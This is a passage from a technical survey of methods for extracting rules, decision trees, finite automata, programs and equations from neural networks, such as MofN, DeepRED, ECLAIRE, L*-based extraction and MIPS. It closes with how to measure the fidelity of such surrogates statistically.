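Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists often repeated one pattern, in which any few inputs from a group would do. Their algorithm, MofN, treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so that it can count active inputs instead of listing combinations. It has six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming links by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
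2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Drop the groups that cannot change whether the unit fires, and those that never affect it in a way that matters on the training examples.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
5. Write each unit as one rule, with a threshold and a weight for each group.
6. Turn that into M-of-N rules where possible. If this would take more than five rules, leave the weighted version.

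In the example, a, b and c form a group with an average weight of 2.0, and d forms its own group. The first group contributes 0, 2, 4 or 6. Adding 0.1 for d never moves the sum past 3.5, so d can be removed. The unit fires when at least two of a, b and c are true, which is again 2-of-{a, b, c}. The running time of MofN grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

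Now raise the threshold to 3.95 and leave the weights alone.

| True inputs | Weighted sum | Fires at 3.5 | Fires at 3.95 | 2-of-{a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| a, c | 4.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| b, c | 3.9 | yes | **no** | yes |
| b, c, d | 4.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| a, d | 2.2 | no | no | no |

The last three columns agree on the other eleven inputs. Subset search would find the new exact rules, which are "a and b", "a and c", and "b and c and d". MofN would return the same rule as before, because averaging changes the 3.9 for b and c to 4.0. Retraining the bias can't fix this, because equal weights make all pairs alike. Requiring all three inputs would be worse, with five errors.

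The rule is therefore wrong on one of the sixteen inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, its fidelity is 15/16, or about 94%. Otherwise its fidelity is 1 − p, where p is the share of inputs in which b and c are true and a and d are false. If that combination makes up 40% of cases, fidelity is 60%, and if no other combination occurs, fidelity is zero. The weight of 0.1 decides the output whenever b and c are true and a is false, even though it looked negligible.

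### Networks built from domain rules

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on networks that could be read as rules before training. Their system KBANN builds such a network from a set of expert rules, with a unit for each conclusion and a link with a large weight for each condition. It also adds links with small weights so that the network can learn conditions missing from the rules. Training corrects the rules, and MofN then translates the network back into rules. The hidden units mostly keep their original meanings, so the new rules can use the original names for them.

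One task was to recognise promoters among 106 DNA sequences, half of which were promoters. The expert rules rejected every sequence, so they were 50% accurate. The other task was to find splice junctions, the points where cells cut out superfluous genetic material, in 1,000 sequences. The expert rules were 61% accurate on this task.

On unseen promoter sequences, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks. MofN's rules were also significantly more accurate than those from subset search, C4.5, and two methods that used the expert rules without a network. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and subset search was much less accurate. For promoters, subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, while one MofN rule set, extracted from a network of about 3,000 links, had nine rules. Several of the nine kept their weighted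 sums, however, and Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky".

Their fidelity figures come from the training examples, which is the easiest place to score well.

| Task | Method | Agreement overall | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 31% |

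MofN's promoter rules agreed with the network on 99% of examples but reproduced only a tenth of its mistakes. A well-trained network makes few mistakes on its own training examples, so its mistakes barely affect the overall agreement rate.

Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that extraction prunes the network by dropping weak links, which removes accidental patterns picked up in training. On artificial problems with 432 possible examples, MofN's rules in all but one case became perfect with less training data than the network needed. So for some training sets, the rules classified every possible example correctly while the network still made errors. In Zhou's terms, this is a success for extraction *using* a network but a failure for extraction *for* a network, because the rules don't match the network's behavior.

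The method depends on units whose meaning is known from the start. An ordinary network begins with random weights, which may not fall into groups, and its hidden units have no predefined meaning. Some researchers have since designed networks from which a person can read a formula directly, but this requires building the network differently.

### Several layers

Layer-by-layer extraction chains the rules for the units backwards from the output, describing each layer in terms of the one before it.

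Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, give a small example using a network with two hidden layers that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. They run a tree learner on the activations that the training inputs produce, and it finds that the output is 0 when one unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372. That unit is in this range when one unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746. The first case occurs when both inputs are off and the second when both are on. Substituting these input conditions for the thresholds gives the rule "if both inputs are off or both are on, then 0; otherwise 1", which is correct for XOR.

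The cut-off values here come from recorded activations, so the rules are fitted to data, as they are in query-based extraction. They can be wrong between and beyond the recorded points. (Validity interval analysis, a method from 1993, accepts a rule only after proving it.)

Errors can accumulate across the layers. If every fitted condition is right for a given input, the combined rules are right, so the rate at which they differ from the network is at most the sum of the conditions' error rates. With 20 conditions, each right on 99% of inputs, this guarantees only 80% fidelity. Actual fidelity may be higher because errors can overlap or cancel.

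The number of rules grows faster still. Suppose an output rule has three conditions, and each takes ten rules to describe in terms of the layer below. Each combination becomes a separate rule, giving 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. If each of the ten rules has three conditions, each of the 1,000 has nine, and repeating the process for another layer gives 1,000 × 10⁹ rules, or a trillion.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) substitutes in this way and deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions as it goes. Even so, about 46% of its 141 runs hit a limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. It did best on XOR with eight inputs, where the output depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted 128 rules of eight conditions each that matched the network perfectly. A tree learner given the same inputs, labelled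 by the network, did no better than chance.

That network was close to ideal for the method. Zilke and colleagues had built it by hand so that its early layers combined inputs in pairs, and DeepRED needed examples of only the four combinations of each pair. On a network trained to recognise the handwritten digit 1, only 4 of 21 runs finished. Zilke reports in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the thesis behind the paper, that one rule set needed 120,426 conditions to reach 94% fidelity, while the tree learner reached about the same fidelity with eight. Another run produced 275,104 rules, and the computer could not finish scoring them within a day.

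### Avoiding the multiplication

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which substitutes whole rules instead of single conditions. For each hidden layer, it fits rules from that layer's activations to the network's output. It then records whether the full "if" part of each rule holds for each training input, and fits new rules that predict this directly from the inputs. Replacing two rules with N1 and N2 new ones gives N1 + N2 rules, whereas replacing two conditions of one rule, as DeepRED does, gives N1 × N2. ECLAIRE also skips the layers in between, so errors pass through at most two fits, however deep the network is. The rules from all layers then vote on the class.

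The comparison included an updated DeepRED and a tree learner that used only the network's labels for the training inputs. Each cell gives fidelity on test data, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | ECLAIRE | DeepRED | Tree learner on network's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs | 91.4% (87) | 88.1% (9,150) | 53% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (4,141) | 93.0% (22) |
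| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (599) | 89.3% (13) |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 87.4% (396) | 81.0% (5,143) | 85.4% (58) |
| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% (1,485) | 86.4% (263) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letters, 26 classes | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.1% (16,203) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but its advantage over the tree learner is much smaller. On the four real tasks with two classes, its fidelity was 0.1 to 2 points higher, but it used two to ten times as many rules. It did worse on letters, although a variant that also fitted rules directly to the inputs reached 64.7%. Looking inside the network made a large difference only on XOR. The tree learner was also a weak baseline, because it made no new queries, unlike TREPAN.

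Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, so all of these figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are. One of their MiniBooNE figures must also be wrong. They report 97.9% accuracy for the network, 91.4% accuracy for ECLAIRE's rules, and 94.6% fidelity, but a 6.5-point gap in accuracy limits fidelity to 93.5%. They give the same 97.9% accuracy for the receptor-type network, which suggests a copying error.

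Trieu and Son keep the rules from multiplying by not substituting one layer's rules into the next. Their system, xDNN(ASP), writes the rules for every layer into one logic program, and a solver chains them together when it classifies an input. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but readers have to follow conditions on unnamed hidden units. Trieu and Son give no rule counts and accept that the program may be hard to inspect by eye.

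Trieu and Son tested the system on the same kind of XOR data as ECLAIRE, using networks with a single hidden layer. The best program was 94% accurate and its network 96.3%. On a harder version with three relevant inputs, the best program was 83.4% accurate and its network 91.9%. They describe the XOR result as high fidelity because the accuracies are close, but they did not measure how often the program and network agree. If both accuracies refer to the same test examples, they imply a fidelity between 90.3% and 97.7% on XOR, and between 75.3% and 91.5% on the harder version.

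The programs did help with redesigning a network. Counting how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules showed that a few units accounted for most of the appearances. Trieu and Son cut one hidden layer from 128 units to 10, and the network stayed about 92% accurate.

### Exact trees from ReLU networks

Exact extraction is always possible for the common type of network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on, only multiplying and adding remain, so the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies a single linear formula in each.

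Suppose one unit computes max(0, x1 − x2), another computes max(0, x2 − x1), and the network outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 1. If x1 is greater than x2, only the first unit is nonzero and the sum is x1 − x2. Otherwise the sum is x2 − x1. The exact tree first tests whether x1 is greater than x2, then whether the corresponding difference exceeds 1.

The same procedure works for any feedforward ReLU network. The tree tests each unit in turn, layer by layer, and each path from root to leaf fixes which units are on and which are off. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree is functionally equivalent to the network, meaning the two match on every possible input, so there is no need to estimate fidelity by sampling. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) converts networks this way, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms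 and ReLU Networks* (2023) does the same for networks that choose actions. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the connection in reverse, training networks to obtain trees.

The tree is exact but unreadable, mainly because of its size. A network with n units gives a tree of depth n, with up to 2ⁿ leaves. Many on/off patterns never occur, however, as in the example, where the two units are never on together. With two inputs and one layer of 24 units, each unit splits the plane along a line, and 24 lines make at most 301 regions. Adding layers removes this limit, because later layers can divide every region again. According to a bound quoted in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020), the same 24 units in three layers of eight can produce at least 9,216 regions.

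The gamma-ray network in ECLAIRE's tests had 112 ReLU units, tiny by current standards, yet its exact tree could have up to 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) leaves. ECLAIRE's 396 rules are few enough to read through, but they disagree with the network on about one input in eight. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trade-off on their own networks. Exact conversion gave the best fidelity, while a second method, which fitted a tree to the last hidden layer and worked back through the weights, gave the most compact trees.

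Even a small exact tree may be hard to read, because its tests are oblique and can involve every input. There is also no general shortcut for predicting the tree's size. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the regions is intractable in the worst case even with one hidden layer, and that approximating the number is also hard with two or more.

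## Extracting automata, formulas and programs

Trees and rules suit networks that take a fixed list of inputs and produce a single answer. Recurrent networks read sequences of any length and store information about earlier symbols in a list of numbers called the hidden state, so a surrogate for one also needs memory, which finite automata and programs with loops have. For larger networks such as language models, researchers have extracted formulas and programs from individual parts, because nobody can yet describe the whole network.

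### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It begins in a start state and accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, give the example of an automaton that accepts repetitions of "ab". It starts in state 0, which is accepting. From state 0, "a" moves it to state 1, and from state 1, "b" moves it back. Any other symbol in either state moves it to an error state that it never leaves. The automaton therefore accepts "abab" but rejects "aba", which ends in state 1, and "abb", whose second "b" moves it to the error state.

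Two strings lead to the same state of the smallest possible automaton exactly when every continuation gives the same result after both. For example, "ab" and "abab" share a state because the same continuations complete both correctly. An automaton's fixed number of states limits what it can do. Checking whether parentheses balance requires tracking how many are still open, and an automaton can only count up to a fixed depth.

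### Clustering hidden states

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from small networks that had learned to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. They supposed that training divides the network's hidden states into separate clusters, each corresponding to one state of an automaton. Their method has five steps:

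1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state the start state.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and see which cell the hidden state moves to. A new cell becomes a new automaton state, while a cell already visited only adds a transition.
4. Repeat from each new cell until no more appear.
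5. Merge redundant states with a standard algorithm.

Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated another extraction method on similar networks.

Giles and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings, and three learned the task. Different values of q gave different automata, many of them very large, so the researchers picked the smallest one that kept recurring, which was identical to the hidden automaton. The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, while the extracted automaton made no mistakes at any length.

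In Zhou's terms, this is a success for extraction *using* a network. But the automaton doesn't describe any of the network's mistakes, which become more common as strings get longer. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings each. The networks' average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% on strings of 100. An automaton that classified every string correctly would therefore have an average fidelity to these networks of 99.2% on the short strings and 95.4% on the long ones.

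Omlin and Giles use the first hidden state that reaches a cell to represent all later ones in that cell. Other methods sample many hidden states, so the same symbol may lead from one cell to several others. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the most frequent transition. Both approaches always produce a deterministic automaton, even if a cell contains hidden states that behave differently.

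### Kolen's objection

As Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993), this procedure can extract a finite automaton from a network that does not behave like one. Two hidden states belong to the same automaton state only if they produce the same outputs for all future inputs. But clustering groups hidden states by how close together they are, and in some systems states that start close together soon separate, which is called sensitivity to initial conditions and is one of the marks of chaos.

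One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and drops any whole-number part. An observer sees A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. Two starting values only 0.001 apart give these sequences:

| Step | First value | Output | Second value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | A | 0.101 | A |
| 1 | 0.200 | A | 0.202 | A |
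| 2 | 0.400 | B | 0.404 | B |
| 3 | 0.800 | C | 0.808 | C |
| 4 | 0.600 | B | 0.616 | B |
| 5 | 0.200 | A | 0.232 | A |
| 6 | 0.400 | B | 0.464 | B |
| 7 | 0.800 | C | 0.928 | C |
| 8 | 0.600 | **B** | 0.856 | **C** |

The gap doubles at every step, so smaller cells only postpone the split. Cells a thousand times smaller gain about ten steps.

If the clustering method uses the three output regions as cells and starts at 0.1, the next value, 0.2, is in the same cell, so the method records a loop and stops. It returns an automaton with one state that outputs A forever, whereas the real sequence begins A, A, B, C, B. Choosing the most frequent transition doesn't help, because half the values in region A stay there and half move to B. The outputs of a finite automaton without inputs must eventually settle into a repeating cycle, but from almost any starting value, the real outputs never do.

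Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units, which outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points all gave the same output at first, but at the seventh step they began to straddle the boundary between A and B. By the fiftieth step they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

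The other half of the objection is that the kind of machine that seems to describe a system depends partly on how the observer divides up what they see. Suppose an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can have any length. No finite automaton can recognise these sequences, because it would have to compare two runs of unlimited length, but a context-free grammar can describe them. If the observer adds a middle region, c, each turn of the same wheel gives three runs of nearly equal length, which even a context-free grammar cannot describe.

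The wheel example matters less for a surrogate for a network that accepts or rejects strings, because the network's own output determines what counts as an observation. Sensitivity to initial conditions is a more serious problem. Kolen's network shows only that it can occur, not that training often causes it. But Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that recurrent networks of this type can learn languages that no finite automaton recognises.

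### Replies to Kolen

Kolen describes two attempts to prevent the problem. Zeng and two co-authors replaced the continuous hidden state with a step function, and Das and Mozer made the network cluster its states during training. Kolen doubted the value of the first, since efficient algorithms for learning such automata already existed. Both approaches change the network, so neither helps with one already trained in the ordinary way. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives an algorithm that builds a network from a given automaton, so it also does not establish how trained networks behave.

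Kolen also accepted that the objection may not matter when the goal is the automaton itself. An engineer who discards the network after extraction only needs the automaton to be right. Kolen made this point about a decade before Zhou drew his distinction.

Merrill and Tsilivis give the best reply for networks that people intend to keep. In a simple recurrent network, each hidden unit outputs a value between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, these values move towards −1 or 1. A network whose units all output exactly −1 or 1 has only finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite automaton.

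To look for this effect, they built a tree with a state for every prefix of every sample string. They then merged two states if the network gave the same answer for both and its hidden states for them pointed in almost the same direction. They tested the method on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small languages over two symbols. With 300 sample strings, it recovered the correct automaton every time for six of the languages and averaged 99.6% accuracy on the seventh, where a clustering baseline scored 57%.

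They also compared one network after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. It was 100% accurate on the development set both times, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton after 20 passes. Extra training also tended to reduce the number of distinct states for six of the seven languages. So a network may become more like an automaton while its accuracy stays the same, and test accuracy cannot measure this change. However, the languages were tiny, and Merrill and Tsilivis warn that LSTMs, a more complex type of recurrent network, can count, so a finite automaton may only approximate them.

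### Learning an automaton from questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the network as the teacher in L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton from two types of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

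Suppose the network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. L* queries the empty string and "0", which the network accepts, and "1", which it rejects, so "1" must lead to a new state. L* then queries "10" (rejected) and "11" (accepted), which fit the two existing states. The table is now complete, and L* proposes the two-state automaton. If the proposal were wrong, L* would use a counterexample to find an ending that separates two strings it had assigned to the same state, and would add a state.

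Membership queries are easy to answer because the network can classify any string, but equivalence queries are hard. Marzouk proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model built from ReLUs is equivalent to a given weighted automaton, which assigns numbers to strings. Random testing can be used instead, but it may take a very long time to find a rare disagreement.

Weiss and colleagues replaced the equivalence query with a comparison between the proposed automaton and a rough map of the network's hidden states. At first the map puts all hidden states in one cell. The algorithm explores both together, shortest strings first, and looks for two types of conflict:

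- The network and the automaton classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* revises the automaton.
- Two strings reach the same cell of the map but different states of the automaton. The algorithm finds an ending that the automaton treats differently in the two states, adds it to both strings and runs them through the network. If the automaton is wrong about either, L* gets a counterexample. If the automaton is right about both, the cell is too coarse and the algorithm splits it.

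A cell therefore splits only when some continuation separates two histories, a test that Kolen criticized clustering methods for omitting. Every counterexample is also a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. But if the search finds no conflict, the two may still differ, because the map is only approximate. In one of 54 extractions from networks trained on random languages, the algorithm accepted a two-state automaton that described its network poorly.

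On the Tomita languages, the method found the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. From networks trained on random ten-state languages, it extracted automata that agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings at each length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. The older method of dividing every unit's range did not finish on these networks within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

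In harder tests, Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Random strings are a poor test because almost none are balanced, so a very simple automaton agrees with the network on most of them. Random testing produced automata that handled parentheses only two or three levels deep and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. The new method produced automata that handled eight levels and agreed with both networks on 99.98% of the training strings. One of its counterexamples was an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

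Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It found seven counterexamples in total. Three were strings that the network wrongly accepted, and the other four only exposed faults in the proposed automata. Random testing found no counterexamples in 400 seconds. But the extraction failed, since the last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The search for counterexamples was more useful than the extracted automaton, because it found mistakes that the test strings had missed.

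### From hidden states to Python

An automaton lists every state separately, so it can be long even when the rule behind it is short. A program can state the rule directly. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that turns a small recurrent network into Python code.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights without changing the function the network computes, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next, it looks for a discrete code in the hidden states. If a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values may stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, scaled by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. Hidden states may also form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, which MIPS treats as one, two or three bits. With such a code, it can write the network's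 behaviour as a table of whole numbers or bits and search for the shortest formula that fits it.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can encode. One bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. The program adds the way children learn to on paper, but in base two. At each position, it takes the two input bits and the old carry, and sets the digit to 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1. It sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of them are 1, which is an M-of-N rule.

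The extracted program may be readable only after the simplification step. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program whose variables start at values such as 198 and 483 and are combined with one another in every line. With the step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when it had to infer the program from examples, and 13 of MIPS's successes were on tasks that it failed. The failures were often close relatives of the successes:

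| MIPS solved | MIPS did not solve |
|---|---|
| Adding two binary numbers | Adding two numbers in base 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Parity of the last 3 bits | Parity of the last 4 bits |
| Size of the difference between two numbers | Difference between the sizes of two numbers |

The researchers had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so these failures happened during extraction. They give two main causes. In some networks, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no short formula fitted it. In others, such as those that find the most frequent digit, the hidden state held continuous quantities with no discrete code. The second cause is a practical version of Kolen's objection, because MIPS assumes that the network is a finite-state machine.

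A task counts as solved only if the program is 100% accurate. The network is also 100% accurate, so the two match on the tested inputs, but they may differ on longer lists or larger numbers. Michaud and colleagues proved that the adder program is correct for all binary numbers, but the proof does not cover the network the program came from.

### Replacing parts of a network with equations

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a network's numerical outputs. It generates many candidates, mutates and recombines those that fit best, and keeps the most accurate at each level of complexity. The search becomes much harder with each extra variable, so researchers usually apply it to parts of a network with few inputs.

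*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software package that can replace any component of a network with formulas. The package records the component's inputs and outputs on sample data and fits a formula to each output. After the replacement, the rest of the network can continue training to compensate for any error.

Splitting a problem into parts makes the search for formulas smaller. Suppose a particle's motion depends on two unknown functions, one for the force between each pair of particles and one for the combined effect. If each function has N candidate formulas, searching for both together means testing N² combinations. If a network learns the functions in separate components, each can be searched for separately, which means testing only 2N formulas. Tan and colleagues trained networks of this type on simulated particles and recovered the correct force law in all four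 systems they tested, including springs and electric charges. Symbolic regression on the raw data failed.

These networks suited extraction because their designers had built in the right structure. Without it, accurate predictions may not lead to a correct law. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vafa and others in which transformers predicted planetary orbits accurately. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's law of gravitation.

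Replacing part of a network with equations can improve its predictions. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and then replaced its central component with equations. The original network predicted that trajectory best, but the version with equations had much lower average error on 200 trajectories with new starting points. It is therefore a better model of the Lorenz system but a less faithful copy of the network. Testing on the training trajectory alone would not have shown this improvement.

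Replacing parts of a language model with equations made its predictions worse. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 feedforward layers, which process each position in a text separately. The activations have too many dimensions for symbolic regression, so they compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8 before fitting equations. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words or word fragments.

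Replacing the layer that mattered least raised perplexity by 0.44 and made the model 2.4% faster. Replacing four layers raised perplexity by up to 3 points, made the model 9.8% faster and reduced memory use by 10.7%. To find the cause of the increase, the researchers compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original layer in between. Perplexity rose about as much as with the equations, or more. Most of the increase therefore came from the compression, so better equations alone would not remove it.

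Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers that a small Llama model gave to arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the correct formula was among the candidates, but the selection rule chose a more complicated one. They interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model. The terms could also be accidents of the fit. Checking the formulas against the model's answers to new questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

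### Programs that imitate attention heads

Language models can now write the surrogate. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. For each token (a word or part of a word), a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. One head may put most of its weight on the previous token, and another on the first token of the text.

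The researchers recorded each head's weights on simple children's stories, gave Claude the strongest ones, and asked it for a program that takes only the text and returns the full table of weights. They then showed Claude where the program did best and worst, and Claude revised it once. Generating programs for all 1,664 heads in four models that are small by current standards, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, cost about $150.

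To score a program, Hayes and colleagues add up the smaller of the actual and predicted attention weights at every position and divide by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its weight 0.7 to 0.3 and the program predicts 0.5 to 0.5, the score is (0.5 + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.5), or 67%, although the program puts 80% of the weight in the right positions. The average score for the best program was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. Scores were much lower for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words in the text.

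For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, so one program can fit many of them. A program may therefore score well by capturing this common pattern while missing whatever is particular to a head.

Replacing heads in the models with the programs is a stronger test. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-imitated heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced.

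Deleting the same heads is a harder baseline to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The researchers infer that the heads replaced first were mostly attention sinks, which put their weight on one token and contribute little. For those heads, the small rise in perplexity is not evidence that the programs captured anything useful.

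The same caution applies to the question-answering results. Replacing 30 to 40% of the models' heads with programs caused no significant drop on six benchmarks, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads worked nearly as well until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and small losses could go unnoticed. Comparing replacement with deletion on perplexity gives better evidence, though the test used stories from the same collection that the researchers used to create the programs.

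Even a perfect program of this type would explain only part of a head, because it reproduces where the head attends, while the original weights still determine what information the head moves. Claude could also use spaCy, a language-processing library whose parsers are trained models, so some programs may rely on another network to parse sentences. A good score on sample texts also doesn't show that a program matches the head on other texts. Researchers working on solver-checked program heads try to address this problem.

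## Measuring how well the rules agree with the network

Every method described so far, except the exact trees for ReLU networks, can return rules that disagree with the network on some inputs. A fidelity percentage measures how often the two agree, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how precise the estimate is and how well a trivial rule would have scored.

### From a count to a fidelity figure

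A fidelity figure that means something takes five steps:

1. State the distribution, meaning where the inputs come from and how often each kind occurs. "Patients referred to this clinic last year" is a distribution, while "test data" is not.
2. Draw inputs from it that played no part in fitting the rules or choosing among them. Trying twenty settings and reporting the best score inflates the figure, even if nobody fitted rules to those inputs.
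3. Run the network and the rules on each input and count the disagreements.
4. Report an interval along with the percentage.
5. Break the result down by class and by region of the input space.

For a measured fidelity p on n independent inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of p. TREPAN's fidelity of 94.1% on 303 heart-disease cases has a standard error of 1.35 points, so the interval is roughly 91% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 2,100 cases. The calculation assumes independent tests of a single tree, but Craven and Shavlik grew several trees and tested each on cases held out from it, so their figure is an average across trees.

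This formula fails when there are no disagreements, because it gives a standard error of zero. In that case, we can instead find the highest disagreement rate that could plausibly have produced no disagreements. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. If there are no disagreements in 3,000 cases, then, with 95% confidence, the rate is at most about 0.1%. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) reports its results this way. For a test that found no mismatch on 80,000 inputs, it gives the error as 0.0000374, almost exactly 3/80,000.

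Even a 0.1% bound on the disagreement rate allows 1,000 disagreements a day in a system that handles a million inputs daily. The bound also holds only for the distribution that the cases came from, and it can become useless if that distribution changes.

The breakdown by region needs the same care, because each region contains fewer cases. REASONX, a tool for reasoning over extracted trees, reports a fidelity for every leaf. If 30 of the 303 heart-disease cases reached a leaf and the tree matched the network on all of them, the disagreement rate at that leaf could still be as high as 9.5%. A tester can generate more inputs for leaves with few cases, provided the new inputs resemble the real ones.

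*LIMEtree* (2020) follows good practice by scoring its surrogates separately on each of the three classes to which the original model assigns the highest probabilities. This exposes differences that an average would hide.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a network screens 10,000 patients and returns "okay" for 9,500 of them and "disease" for 500. A rule that always returns "okay" has 95% fidelity, although it contains no information about how the network tells patients apart. If a set of extracted rules matches the network on 9,450 of the "okay" cases and 350 of the "disease" cases, its fidelity is 98%, only three points higher.

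Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

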